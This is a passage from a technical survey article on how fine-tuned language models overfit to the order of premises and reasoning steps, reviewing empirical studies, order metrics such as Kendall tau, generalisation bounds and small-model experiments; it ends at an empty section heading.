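# Overfitting to the order of reasoning steps in fine-tuned language models

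## Reasoning chains, fine-tuning and the orders a problem can take

Overfitting to the order of reasoning steps occurs when a language model learns not only how to solve a kind of problem but also the order in which its training examples presented it. The model then does well on new problems in that order and worse on the same problems in another. In *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on arithmetic questions whose sentences always came in the order needed to solve them. The model correctly answered 77.6% of new questions in that order, 43.8% when the sentences were in random order and 37.8% when they were in reverse order.

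### What fine-tuning on worked solutions rewards

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they then train it further on questions paired with given answers, which it learns to reproduce token by token. For reasoning tasks, the given answer normally includes a reasoning chain (also called a chain of thought), which consists of the written steps between the question and the final answer. Developers use these chains to improve reasoning and to pass it from large models to smaller ones, but *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) points out that researchers still understand little about when this kind of learning fails.

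If *q* is the question and *y₁, y₂, …* are the tokens of the given chain and answer, training lowers the quantity

loss = − Σₜ log P(*yₜ* | *q*, *y₁ … yₜ₋₁*)

Given the question and the reference text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and receives a penalty that shrinks as the probability of the actual next token grows. The formula has no term for whether a step is true or, what matters for order, whether another step would have done just as well.

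Some word problems can be solved in more than one order. For example, suppose Ana has 6 apples, Ben has 2 more than Ana, Cem has twice as many as Ana, and Dia has as many as Ben and Cem together. How many apples does Dia have? Ben has 8 and Cem has 12, so Dia has 20. A solver can work out either Ben's or Cem's number first, but suppose every chain in the training set starts with Ben's. A model that gives "Ben" and "Cem" a probability of one half each correctly reflects that choice, but its loss on that token is ln 2, about 0.69. A model that is certain of "Ben" has zero loss there. Over thousands of examples, training favours the second model, even though it represents the problem no better than the first. A training set's canonical order is the single order it uses throughout, whether for the sentences of the question or for the steps of the solution.

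Correctness still matters. If the given chains are correct, a model has to get the numbers right to predict them well. But *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters could improve by training on model-written chains that all ended in wrong answers, and often improved more than they did from correct chains written by people. It suggests this is partly because the model-written text was closer to what the trained model would have produced, and partly because a chain with a wrong ending often contains many correct steps. When the experimenters deliberately added errors, performance fell steadily.

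A fixed order can also allow a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training form without following the dependencies. If every question lists its facts in solving order, the rule "for the next step, use the next sentence" always works during training. A model that follows this rule never has to work out what Dia's total depends on, so it is likely to fail when Dia's sentence comes first.

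*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) describes an accidental shortcut of this kind. A program generated questions about people standing in a line ("Is Heather in front of Michelle?"), and an early version listed the names at the top of each question in the order in which the people stood. Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned on those questions, scored 100% on new ones with the same flaw. Nearly all of its apparent learning was reading the order off the list. Once Jiang and Zhai shuffled the names, it scored 62.3%, about five points better than the same model without fine-tuning, on questions where guessing gets half right.

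### Three changes that leave the answer alone

The dependency graph of a problem has an arrow from each step to every step that uses its result, and it contains no cycles. The apples problem has four steps, one per person. Arrows run from Ana to both Ben and Cem, and from each of them to Dia, so the graph looks like a diamond with Ana at one end and Dia at the other. No arrow joins Ben and Cem.

The premise order is the order in which the question states its facts and rules. Four sentences can come in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and Dia has 20 apples in all of them. The order doesn't affect the answer here because the sentences describe a fixed state of affairs. With a sequence of events, the order can matter. If Ana starts with 6 apples, picks 2 more and then doubles what she has, she ends up with 16, but if she doubles first, she ends up with 14. When Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) built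 R-GSM for *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a set of 220 reordered problems from the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, they therefore left out problems whose sentences follow a sequence of events. They also checked by hand that reordering hadn't changed the answers to the remaining problems.

The step order is the order in which the reasoning chain carries out its steps, and here there is much less room. A step order is valid (mathematicians say "topological") if every step comes after the steps it depends on. Ana has to come first and Dia last, which leaves only two valid step orders: Ana, Ben, Cem, Dia and Ana, Cem, Ben, Dia. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, divide the number of valid step orders by the number of all conceivable ones and call the result the Topological Freedom Index. For the apples it is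 2/24, or about 0.08. Real datasets vary a lot on this measure. He and colleagues had a language model write chains for existing logic problems, and about half of the chains for one dataset, FOLIO, came out below 0.1. For another, RuleTaker, 44% came out above 0.9, which means that almost any order would do. (They suspect that some of those loose chains were simply not very good.)

Rewording a sentence leaves both orders unchanged. For example, "Ben has 2 more than Ana" can become "Ana has 2 fewer than Ben". The fact and the graph stay the same, but the sentence now gives Ana's number in terms of Ben's. The solver needs Ben's number in terms of Ana's, so it has to turn the subtraction into an addition.

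A model's sensitivity to one of these changes doesn't seem to predict its sensitivity to the others. In the corrected version of their standing-in-line test, Jiang and Zhai changed the order and the wording separately. Reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting every premise in the converse form, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy", lowered their accuracy by a further 9.1 and 11.2 points respectively. However, the premises in the original questions were already in random order, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when premises are moved out of solving order.

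"Shuffled" means different things in different papers. Chen and colleagues shuffle the sentences of a question. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) moves groups of words inside GSM8K questions in Hindi and Malayalam. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) scrambles the individual words of each supporting fact, with minimal effect on the models it tested. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) permutes the lines of a finished reasoning chain and tests whether a model can still pick out the answer. It mostly can, but finding "Dia has 20" in a scrambled solution is much easier than producing a solution in an unfamiliar order. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) shuffles the premises in the training data of models that write no steps at all.

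Studies of one kind of change are often cited as evidence about another. He and colleagues carefully separate premise order from step order in their experiments, but in their introduction they use the same two findings to motivate both. One is the drop of up to 40% that Chen and colleagues found after reordering premises. The other is the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" fails to infer "B is A"; He and colleagues cite a fall from 96.7% to 0.1%. The reversal curse concerns the direction of a single fact memorised in training. Neither finding involves the order of steps in a reasoning chain, so separate evidence is needed to show whether models are rigid about step order.

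### Measuring how far an order has moved

Researchers usually describe a reordering by its Kendall tau, a number between −1 and 1. Take every pair of items and check whether the two orders agree about which comes first. A pair on which they agree is concordant, and a pair on which they disagree is discordant. Then

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for a full reversal. Suppose the apples question originally states its facts in the order Ana, Ben, Cem, Dia, and a reordered version states them in the order Dia, Ana, Ben, Cem. Four items make six pairs. The three pairs among Ana, Ben and Cem keep their order, so they are concordant. Dia now comes before the other three, so the three pairs that include Dia are discordant, and tau is (3 − 3)/6 = 0.

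Papers tend to describe a tau of 0 as "random", which can mislead. The order just given has a tau of 0 with only one sentence out of place, and five other orders of the same four sentences have the same tau. A high tau can mislead too. Ana, Cem, Ben, Dia is just as good an order for solving the problem as Ana, Ben, Cem, Dia, but swapping Ben and Cem lowers tau to (5 − 1)/6, about 0.67, which is a third of the way from perfect order to no order.

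Tau also depends on the reference order. Chen and colleagues measure it from what they call the forward order, in which the rules appear in the sequence the proof uses them. He and colleagues measure it from the order in which the dataset lists its premises, and treat that as the order the reasoning requires. But a dataset may not list its premises in that order. Chen and colleagues note that GSM8K problems are not always in the most convenient order, and that their rewriting sometimes helped a model.

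### What would count as overfitting to order

Test problems are in-distribution if they have the same form as the training data and out-of-distribution if they don't. For a model fine-tuned on questions in solving order, the apples problem with new names and numbers is in-distribution, but putting Dia's sentence first makes it out-of-distribution. A problem can be out-of-distribution in several ways at once. Yao and colleagues trained on questions that needed two or three steps and tested on questions that needed one to four, so the averages quoted at the start reflect unfamiliar length as well as unfamiliar order. The effect of order is larger at three steps, a length the model had trained on, where it scored 79.5% in solving order, 10.5% in random order and 5.5% in reverse.

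The obvious sign of overfitting is a gap, measured as accuracy on the canonical form minus accuracy on the reordered form. But a gap alone is weak evidence. Shuffled questions may be harder because the solver has to search for the fact it needs next, and the model's design can also produce a gap by itself. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, rearranged whole parts of multiple-choice prompts and found that 21 models averaged 69.3% with the reading passage first and 54.5% with it last. The gap was nearly the same in nine base models and in versions of those models that had undergone instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow requests). They attribute the gap to causal attention, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it, so answer options placed before the passage are processed without any information from it. Models whose attention runs in both directions showed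 almost no gap. Causal attention may well cause similar trouble when a sentence about Dia comes before anything about Ben or Cem, regardless of the training data.

So the evidence has to be a difference between gaps, and there are two ways to get one.

One test for overfitting is whether the gap grows after fine-tuning. In He and colleagues' results, averaged over three logic datasets, fine-tuning on reasoning chains changed the gap from 1.9 points to 1.8 for Llama-3-8B, from 2.0 to 3.0 for Llama-2-13B, and from 0.1 to 2.3 for Mistral-7B. By this measure, the models overfit little or not at all. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yao and colleagues, whose program put every training question in solving order, while He and colleagues used existing datasets unchanged.

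The before-and-after comparison can mislead when the untuned model cannot do the task, because a model that is guessing on both forms has no gap between them. On LogicNLI, a dataset with four possible labels, the three untuned models scored between 24.9% and 28.9%, which is roughly chance. If fine-tuning raised a model from 25% on both forms to 90% on the canonical form and 70% on the reordered one, its gap would grow by 20 points, even though the model had learned something that carries over to the new order.

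The other way, which avoids this problem, is to fine-tune the same model twice, once on a single order and once on many, and compare the gaps between its scores in solving order and random order. When Yao and colleagues added copies of the training questions with the sentences shuffled, Llama-3.2-3B scored 80.8% in solving order, 80.0% in random order and 80.8% in reverse. The gap between solving order and random order was 0.8 points, compared with 33.8 after training on one order. Neither the difficulty of shuffled questions nor causal attention easily explains this difference, since both models had the same architecture and were tested on the same questions. The comparison is clearest when both training sets are the same size, because extra copies also give the model more training. Adding reordered or reworded questions is called query augmentation, and adding other correct reasoning chains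 for the same question is called chain augmentation.

By this standard, some claims of overfitting are premature. Yao and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-math-7B, a released model they had not fine-tuned. It did worse on reordered questions, which they described as overfitting to solving order. They may be right, but without a comparison model or knowledge of what the developers trained on, they can't rule out the other causes.

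Average accuracy can also hide differences on individual questions, because gains on some cancel out losses on others. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on Jiang and Zhai's original questions and 72.0% on the reworded and reshuffled versions, but on 32.9% of the pairs it got exactly one of the two versions right. Some of these differences come from randomness in how the model generates text. When the experimenters sent it identical prompts twice, on a somewhat shorter range of problems, about a fifth of the answers changed.

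A model that passes these tests may still represent order internally. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models problems such as finding G(F(3)) from a list of rules like F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, with the rules in 50 different orders. The more accurate models tended to have internal states that separated the orders more clearly, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.86. On the hardest setting, the correlation was inconclusive after Tao adjusted for model size, and a correlation across 16 models cannot show that tracking order improves accuracy. The results do suggest that overfitting to order is best judged from a model's answers.

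## What theory says about training on a single order

The fine-tuning loss adds up a penalty for each token, but the same sum can run over whole steps. If the reference chain for question *q* has the steps *s₁, s₂, …*, then

loss = − Σᵢ log p(*sᵢ* | *q*, *s₁ … sᵢ₋₁*)

This follows from the chain rule of probability. The probability of a chain is the probability of its first step, times the probability of its second step given the first, and so on, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. For the apples problem the sum has four terms, one per person. Each term splits again, because a model that predicts "Cem has 2 × 6 = 12" has to predict that Cem comes next and then that his number is 12:

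− log p(step) = − log p(who comes next) − log p(the number, given who)

The second part is arithmetic. Order enters through the first part, and a model can get that part right in more than one way.

### Two rules that fit the data equally well

Suppose every training question lists its premises in solving order and every chain takes them one at a time from the top. A model could choose its next step by either of two rules:

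- **List rule:** use the next premise in the list (the shortcut from the previous section).
- **Dependency rule:** use a premise whose inputs are already known, and if there are several, take the one nearest the top.

On this training set, the two rules always make the same choice. The first premise needs no inputs, so both rules start there. If they have agreed so far, the chain has used every premise above the next one. The next premise depends only on those above it, so its inputs are known. It is also the highest unused premise, so both rules pick it. Their losses are therefore equal on every example.

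Without the tie-break in the dependency rule, a model would incur the ln 2 loss from the earlier example when choosing between Ben and Cem. Training on a canonical order is therefore neutral between the two rules only if the dependency rule also follows the list order wherever it has a free choice.

If Dia's premise moves to the front, the question reads Dia, Ana, Ben, Cem. A model following the list rule has to start with Dia before it has numbers for Ben and Cem, so it has to make them up. If it writes 5 + 7 = 12, its total for Dia is wrong even if it then works out Ana, Ben and Cem correctly. A model following the dependency rule skips Dia's premise three times while it finds 6, 8 and 12, then returns to it and gets 20.

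The list rule works on exactly the premise orders that are also valid step orders. In the apples problem, that is only 2 of the 24, so a shuffled test separates the two rules sharply. When each premise supplies one step, this fraction is the Topological Freedom Index of He and colleagues. On a problem with an index above 0.9, a model following the list rule would succeed on more than 90% of shuffled versions, so a small gap there is weak evidence against the shortcut.

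### The cost of variety

A canonical order is also the cheapest kind of data to predict. The reason is a standard identity, which appears in a proof in *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024):

average loss = H(P) + D(P ‖ Q)

Here P is the distribution of the data and Q is the model's distribution. H(P) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the data are. D(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss due to mismatch between the model and the data. The divergence is never negative, so no model's average loss can be lower than the entropy.

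Suppose a question has *m* valid step orders and each training chain follows one of them, chosen at random with equal chances. Each order has probability 1/*m*, so the entropy of the order is

H = Σ (1/*m*) · log₂ *m* = log₂ *m* bits per chain

For the apples problem, *m* is 2, so the minimum loss from step order is 1 bit, or ln 2 nats. All of it comes from the second step, where the chain goes to either Ben or Cem. A model that gave Ben a probability of 90% would have an average loss of about 1.74 bits, and the extra 0.74 is the KL term. The minimum rises quickly for problems that constrain the order less. Ten independent numbers followed by their total have 3,628,800 valid step orders, which gives a minimum of almost 22 bits per chain. If the training set always uses the same order, the minimum is log₂ 1 = 0.

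On a canonical order, a model that follows the list rule already has the lowest possible loss on the choice of step. Training changes a model only in ways that lower its loss, so it would not switch the model to the dependency rule.

If the premises are shuffled so that Dia's sentence comes first, but the reference chain still starts with Ana, a model following the list rule expects Dia. If it gives Ana a probability of 1%, its loss on that choice is 6.6 bits, while a model following the dependency rule has almost no loss. If the experimenters keep the old chain, a model can no longer tell from the shuffled question whether Ben or Cem originally came first, so up to 1 bit of unavoidable loss returns. Rewriting the chain so that ties follow the new list removes this loss.

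Varying the step order while leaving the premises in solving order has a less direct effect. The list rule is now wrong in half of the apples chains. To reach the 1-bit floor, a model has to divide its probability between Ben and Cem and give none to Dia. It can do this by tracking which steps are ready, but if every training problem had the same diamond shape, it could do just as well by swapping the second and third sentences half the time. Varying the step order therefore favors the dependency rule only if the dependency graphs vary too, and even then no training question opens with Dia.

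Penalizing the list rule also does not guarantee that a model will learn the dependency rule. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, models that write no steps were trained on shuffled premises but still learned a different shortcut, which failed on many longer problems.

### Whether a model can undo a shuffle at all

All this assumes that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can follow the dependency rule when the premises are out of order. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler task in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*. The network receives a shuffled sequence and a description of the shuffle, and has to produce the original sequence. They proved that a simplified transformer with causal attention cannot do this in general, however many layers it has. Any real reordering moves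 at least one item to an earlier position, and causal attention doesn't let information travel to earlier positions.

The task becomes possible with only two layers if either the causal restriction is removed or blank tokens are added to the end of the input. The blank tokens give the network positions from which it can attend to the whole sequence. Alur and colleagues conjecture that reasoning chains help partly by providing such positions, whatever the words in them mean.

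If so, their result is less of an obstacle for the models discussed here. A reasoning chain comes after all four sentences of the apples problem, so every step can draw on all of them, including Dia's. The proof covers networks made only of attention layers, with a particular way of encoding positions. It concerns what such a network could compute with the best possible settings and doesn't address whether training would find them.

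### A bound for chains built from familiar steps

Other theorems address how reasoning chains generalise out of distribution, though the main ones are not about order. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) considers a model that has learned individual steps but has never seen a complete chain for the target task. For example, a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German might have to translate English into German through French.

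They assume that every state (the question plus the steps so far) contains all the information the next step needs, and that it has exactly one correct next step, *k* tokens long. The model always writes its most probable token. They also cap the loss on any token at a maximum B. Finally, the training examples for each step come from the same distribution as the states that a correct chain would pass through at test time. Under these assumptions, for a chain of *T* steps,

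R ≤ (B · *k* / log 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

R is the model's expected loss on the final answer when it continues from its own steps, and Rᵢ is its expected loss on step *i* when all the earlier steps are correct.

The proof bounds the probability of a first mistake. Until that mistake, the model's chain is identical to the correct one, so its accuracy on correct chains determines how likely the first mistake is at each step. If the model writes a wrong token, it gave the right token a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2 on that token and at least (log 2)/*k* when averaged over a step of *k* tokens. A model with a low average loss therefore can't make many mistakes. With four steps of ten tokens each and an average loss of 0.001 per token, the chance of any mistake in the chain is at most about 5.8%.

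A second theorem accounts for training on a finite sample. With *n* examples per step and a model of fixed size, it adds a term proportional to √(*T*/*n*) to the bound. Because one model learns from all the steps, this term grows more slowly with chain length than the *T*/√*n* that would result from treating the steps separately.

None of this covers a change of premise order. The question is part of every state, so shuffling its premises changes the states, which breaks the assumption that training and test steps share a distribution. Liang and colleagues have a version for this case that adds a discrepancy for each step. The discrepancy is the largest difference in average loss between training states and test states for any model in the class under study.

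The list rule makes this version of the bound useless for the apples problem. Suppose the class includes a model that follows the list rule with complete confidence. It has zero loss on the choice of step in training and picks the wrong first step whenever Dia's sentence comes first. If the model also gets the training arithmetic right, the discrepancy for that step is at least (log 2)/*k*. Multiplying this by B · *k* / log 2 gives B, so the bound only guarantees that the loss won't exceed its maximum. The bound is just as uninformative for a model that follows the dependency rule perfectly, because the discrepancy depends on the whole class of models.

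Their experiments don't test the effect of order either. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to apply operations such as reversing or rotating to strings of Greek letters. After training on three-step chains, it solved 79.3% of nine-step problems, compared with 5.1% after training on final answers alone. This is good evidence that models can reuse steps in longer chains. But each question lists the operations in the order the model has to perform them, so a model could solve every problem even if all it had learned about order was to do the next operation in the list.

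### A bound for problems of a new length

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, compare training with and without reasoning chains. Their theorem concerns problems that a solver works through from left to right, where each step uses the current input and the results of earlier steps. The training problems have two lengths, and the test problems have a length *n* between them. The first *n* steps of a long chain are also a full set of steps for the shorter problem made up of its first *n* inputs, so the long training examples contain worked examples of the test length. The theorem states that

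D(test ‖ training, with chains) ≤ (1 − C) · D(test ‖ training, without chains)

where D is again the KL divergence and C, the coverage, is the probability that the steps of a test problem appear at the start of some training chain. The proof assumes that a covered problem involves no shift at all and that a chain gives no help on an uncovered one.

Their formula for coverage is C = *M* / (*N* · *vⁿ*), for *M* long training problems, *N* test problems and *v* possible values of each input. C is usually tiny. For example, one of their tasks is to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. If each test list has 10 numbers, each with 50 possible values, there are almost 10¹⁷ possible lists, and 30,000 training examples would cover less than one in a trillion of them. The theorem then guarantees almost no benefit from chains, even though Wang and colleagues' small models benefited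 a great deal. Something other than this kind of coverage must explain most of that improvement.

The theorem doesn't cover changes in premise order. By definition, each step can use only inputs that have already appeared, so every problem it covers is in solving order. Extending the idea of coverage to the apples problem doesn't help, because no training question in solving order begins with Dia's sentence. C is therefore 0, and the bound doesn't guarantee any reduction.

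Another theorem in the same paper, about training that leaves out parts of the chain, assumes that only one sequence of tokens leads to the right answer. This is false for any problem with two valid step orders. Wang and colleagues also recommend placing the tokens that a step needs close by and in causal order. The theorem they cite for this shows that an irrelevant token slows learning in a simple linear model, but it doesn't compare one order with another. Still, if the advice is right, a consistent, well-chosen order could be easier to learn from, even though it lets the model learn the shortcut.

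### From an available shortcut to a learned one

The two-rules argument shows that a shortcut is available, but it can't show that a pretrained model will learn it. When two rules have equal loss, which one the model learns depends on where it starts and how training changes it. Pretraining includes a great deal of text in which facts come in an inconvenient order, so the model may already follow something like the dependency rule before fine-tuning begins, and training on a canonical order doesn't penalize it for continuing. But the list rule is simpler, since a model only has to keep its place in the list, so a model may well learn it first. Neither of the formal results on reasoning chains proves that this happens.

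Test scores alone also don't show which rule a model learned. The model that Yao and colleagues trained on one order did very badly on three-step questions in reverse, as the list rule predicts, but a model that handled reversed text poorly in general could score just as badly. Looking inside the model may not settle the question, because the dependency rule also requires tracking where each premise is. The traces of premise order that Tao found inside accurate models are compatible with either rule.

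## Small models trained from scratch and tested on new forms

Outsiders rarely know which premise orders were in a pretrained model's training data, so some researchers train a network from random weights using only problems that a program generates. They know every training example, so they can leave out one form and then test the model on it. The drawback is that the problems have to be very simple.

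### Arithmetic without written steps

For *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2, a small and fairly old type of transformer, on problems like this one:

m = 16 − 5, z = m − 11, b = z + 22. What is b?

The first step combines two numbers, and each later step combines a new number with the variable from the step before. Arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning results wrap around to 0 after 22, so every number fits in one token. The model had to answer immediately, without writing down m or z. Each problem has only one valid step order, out of 120 possible orders for a five-step problem.

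The training set contained every possible one-step problem and 25,000 templates for each length from two to five steps. Each template appeared twice, with different letters as variable names. When each appeared only once, the model failed even on familiar templates with new letters. The test set excluded problems that shared more than their first step with the start of a training problem, to stop the model from looking up intermediate results.

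When the premises were always in solving order, the model solved 100% of new problems with up to five steps. It solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it had not been trained on problems of those lengths.

Lin and colleagues then used activation patching to see how the model did this. They ran the model on a problem and on a copy with one number changed, then reran the original with part of the network's internal state replaced by that from the changed copy. If this lowers the score of the right answer, that part of the state matters. The parts that mattered formed a diagonal, from the end of the first step in the early layers to the ends of later steps in deeper layers. In a second test, they changed the numbers in the first two steps but kept the second step's result the same, for example by replacing 4 + 6 + 5 with 4 + 1 + 10. The effect faded from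 the third step on, so the later steps were evidently using the stored result.

They also limited how far back each token could attend. With a window of six tokens, the length of one step, the model could no longer solve five-step problems. It quickly recovered once the window reached into the previous step.

All this suggests that the model did calculate step by step, but not that it followed the dependency rule. As Lin and colleagues point out, it had no need to keep track of variables, because each one always came from the step before. It could ignore the letters and carry a running result from line to line, which is the list rule with correct arithmetic. A test on shuffled premises would show whether it did, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices include one for the fixed-order model, so the decisive cells are missing from the comparison on five-step problems:

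| Premises in training | Tested in solving order | Tested in reverse order | Tested in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in solving order | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Shuffled | 43% | 38% | 37% |

Without those two cells, we cannot calculate how much training on a single order widened the gap, but the experiment does show what happened when the order varied.

### What the model learned from shuffled premises

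For the second row, the training set included up to five premise orders of each template, about 850,000 problems in all. The model still solved every two-step problem, but its accuracy fell to 81–87% at three steps, depending on the test order, and to 51–57% at four.

Most of the model's errors occurred because it did badly whenever it had to subtract a variable, as in z = 11 − m, rather than a constant, as in z = m − 11.

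In the example above, m is 11, so z is 0 and b is 22. A model can get this without working out m or z, by collecting the numbers with the signs in front of them: 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22. If the second premise is changed to z = 11 − m, the correct answer is still 22, but collecting the numbers gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, which is 21 modulo 23. The correct expansion is 11 − (16 − 5) + 22, where the 16 and the 5 have changed sign. To change the right signs, a model has to follow the dependencies and track which numbers went into m.

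On five-step problems in solving order, the model scored 92% when no step subtracted a variable, 20% when one step did, and 3% to 5% when two or more did, which is close to the 4% expected from guessing. A quarter of the steps after the first subtract a variable, so about 32% of five-step problems have no such step. Those problems account for about 29 of the 43 points in the table.

This also explains why the test order made so little difference, since a sum is the same whichever line the model reads first. A small gap between orders therefore doesn't prove that a model follows dependencies, because a shortcut that ignores order also produces a small gap.

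Activation patching supported this explanation. When no step subtracted a variable, only the internal states at the numbers and at the output mattered, whatever the premise order. When steps did subtract variables, the state at a variable's own position mattered too. But Lin and colleagues patched a 24-layer GPT-2 trained from pretrained weights, because the models trained from scratch were too inaccurate to analyse.

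Results in the appendices complicate the claim that models trained on shuffled premises just collect numbers. On five-step problems in random order with three subtracted variables, the 24-layer pretrained model scored 35%. After training on far more data, including 500,000 five-step templates, it scored 81%, which a model that only collected numbers could not have done. It still scored just 44% when all four steps that could subtract a variable did so. Such problems are rare, making up one in 256 five-step templates, or about 98 of the original 25,000. But rarity can't fully explain the low score, because the fixed-order model learned from the same templates and its accuracy barely depended on how many variables were subtracted.

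Order also mattered more in the appendices' experiments. With three subtracted variables and the original amount of data, the 24-layer pretrained model scored 97% with premises in solving order and 6% with them in reverse order, even though its training premises were shuffled. With the larger dataset, those scores were 92% and 90%. Adding more orders of the same templates worked less well. The model quickly overfitted when the training set included every possible order, a total of 7.6 million problems.

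These results count against the simple story that a fixed order teaches the list rule and a varied order teaches the dependency rule.

However, none of these models wrote a reasoning chain. When the premises are in reverse order, causal attention forces a model that doesn't write its steps to do most of its computation after the last premise, in whatever layers remain. A model that writes its steps can find m, then z, then b. Variety in premise order might help such a model much more.

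### Letter strings with written steps

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models to write their steps. Their program, DataAlchemy, generates questions that each give a four-letter string and two operations to apply in order. Operation F1 shifts each letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. For APPL with F1 and then F2, the model should write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer, CCYN. There are 456,976 possible strings. The default model was a GPT-2 with four layers and about 68,000 parameters.

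When the test used the same pair of operations as the training data, the model got 100% of full chains right. In another experiment, the model was trained on every pairing of the operations F1 and F2 except F1 followed by F1, then tested only on that pairing. It wrote the correct intermediate step every time but got the final answer right in 0.01% of cases.

In one error, a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 received the string HUSP and instructions to apply F1 twice. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then applied F2 and answered HFCU. Applying F1 again would have returned the string to HUSP.

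The result closest to overfitting to step order came from swapping the two operations. A model trained on F1 followed by F2 answered every question about F2 followed by F1 correctly but got every intermediate step wrong. F1 changes letters and F2 changes positions, so the answer is the same in either order. APPL becomes NCCY and then CCYN if F1 comes first, or PPLA and then CCYN if F2 does. The model seems to have kept to the order it had learned and reached the right answers by luck.

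Zhao and colleagues checked this with F3, which reverses the string. The order of F2 and F3 changes the result. APPL becomes ALPP if F2 comes first and PPAL if F3 comes first. Models trained on one order got no answers right on the other.

The two-rules argument makes these failures less surprising. If every training question names F1 and then F2, a model can ignore the names and always perform the same two operations without increasing its loss. Even in the training set with three pairings, F2 always follows when F1 comes first, so "after F1, do F2" fits every example. The experiment shows that small models learn such rules when the data allow it, but it doesn't show that they would do so if the training data contained dozens of operations in many combinations.

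Swapping the operations also isn't quite the same as reordering a solution. The question sets which operation comes first, whereas in the apples problem the solver can start with either Ben or Cem.

Accuracy also fell to zero when the strings contained familiar letters in unfamiliar arrangements, or letters missing from the training data. A model trained on strings from the first half of the alphabet wrote an intermediate string with letters from that half even when the question used only letters from the second half.

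Changing the length had a similar effect. After training on four-letter strings, the model produced no fully correct chains for strings of two, three, five or six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, it produced a four-letter answer. Models trained on two operations also failed on questions with one or three. Replacing some of the training data with examples of the new length raised accuracy at that length, but as the share of new examples grew, the model lost its ability to solve problems of the original length.

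Zhao and colleagues changed the format of the questions by inserting meaningless tokens, deleting tokens or replacing them. Insertions hurt performance the most and deletions the least. Noise in the letters or the operation names had a large effect, while noise elsewhere in the prompt rarely mattered. These results are poor evidence about rewording because many of the changes alter the problem itself. Removing the name of the second operation, for example, changes the task.

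### A little data in the new form

The small models improved rapidly after fine-tuning on a few examples of an unfamiliar pairing of operations. Zhao and colleagues tried various fractions of the new data and found that about 0.015% was generally enough. If that is a fraction of all 456,976 strings, it comes to about 69 examples.

Zhao and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a patch because it slightly widens the range of familiar problems without giving the model a general ability to reason. But sixty-nine examples can't teach a model hundreds of thousands of answers individually, so the model must have learned a rule that applies to other strings, probably by reusing part of what it already knew. A model can therefore fail completely on a new form and still need very little further training to handle it. If the same holds for order, a large gap after training on a canonical order might also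 take little training to close, although Zhao and colleagues changed the operations and not the order of any premises.

### How much of the chain to write

Wang and colleagues, whose coverage theorem appears in the previous section, tested how much of the reasoning chain a model needs to see in training. They trained six-layer transformers from scratch on two tasks. One was the longest increasing subsequence task, with lists of 4 and 16 numbers in training and 10 in the test. The other was counting the routes along a path with some forbidden positions, with paths of 20 and 40 positions in training and 30 in the test. For a third task, working out hidden equations from observed values, they fine-tuned a small pretrained model, Phi-3.5-mini.

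| Task | Training data | Familiar sizes | New size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest increasing subsequence | answers only | 97% | 14% |
| Longest increasing subsequence | full chains | 99.5% | 75% |
| Path counting | answers only | 83% | 21% |
| Path counting | full chains | 100% | 81% |

The models that wrote chains did better despite stricter scoring, which also counted their intermediate results. More data did not make up for missing chains, as models trained only on answers reached about 30% on the new sizes even with 10 million training examples.

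Wang and colleagues also removed steps at random, giving each step a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of staying in the training chain. Models that saw more of the steps generally did better on new sizes, and those trained with only 30% or 50% of the steps did noticeably worse than those trained on full chains. With between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, models trained on full chains reached 55% to 75% accuracy on new sizes, while models with less complete chains stayed below 40%. This makes sense because a model has to work out any missing step without writing it down. If a chain for the apples problem goes from Ben straight to Dia, the model still has to work out that Cem has 12 apples. Lin and colleagues' models had to do this kind of work throughout.

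On the equation task, accuracy on new sizes was 94.7% when the chain repeated the information each step needed just before that step, and 12.6% when it didn't. Without the repetition, accuracy on the training problems also fell, from 97.4% to 43.6%, so that model had not properly learned the task. Repetition puts the relevant facts close by and in a convenient order, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

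This is good evidence that detailed chains help small models with new problem sizes. But the problems in the two small-model tasks are always in solving order, like the problems their theorem covers. None of these three projects includes the most informative experiment for premise order. That experiment would train two groups of small models to write full chains, one on a canonical order and the other on a varied order, and then test both on shuffled premises.

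### Whether the results carry over to pretrained models

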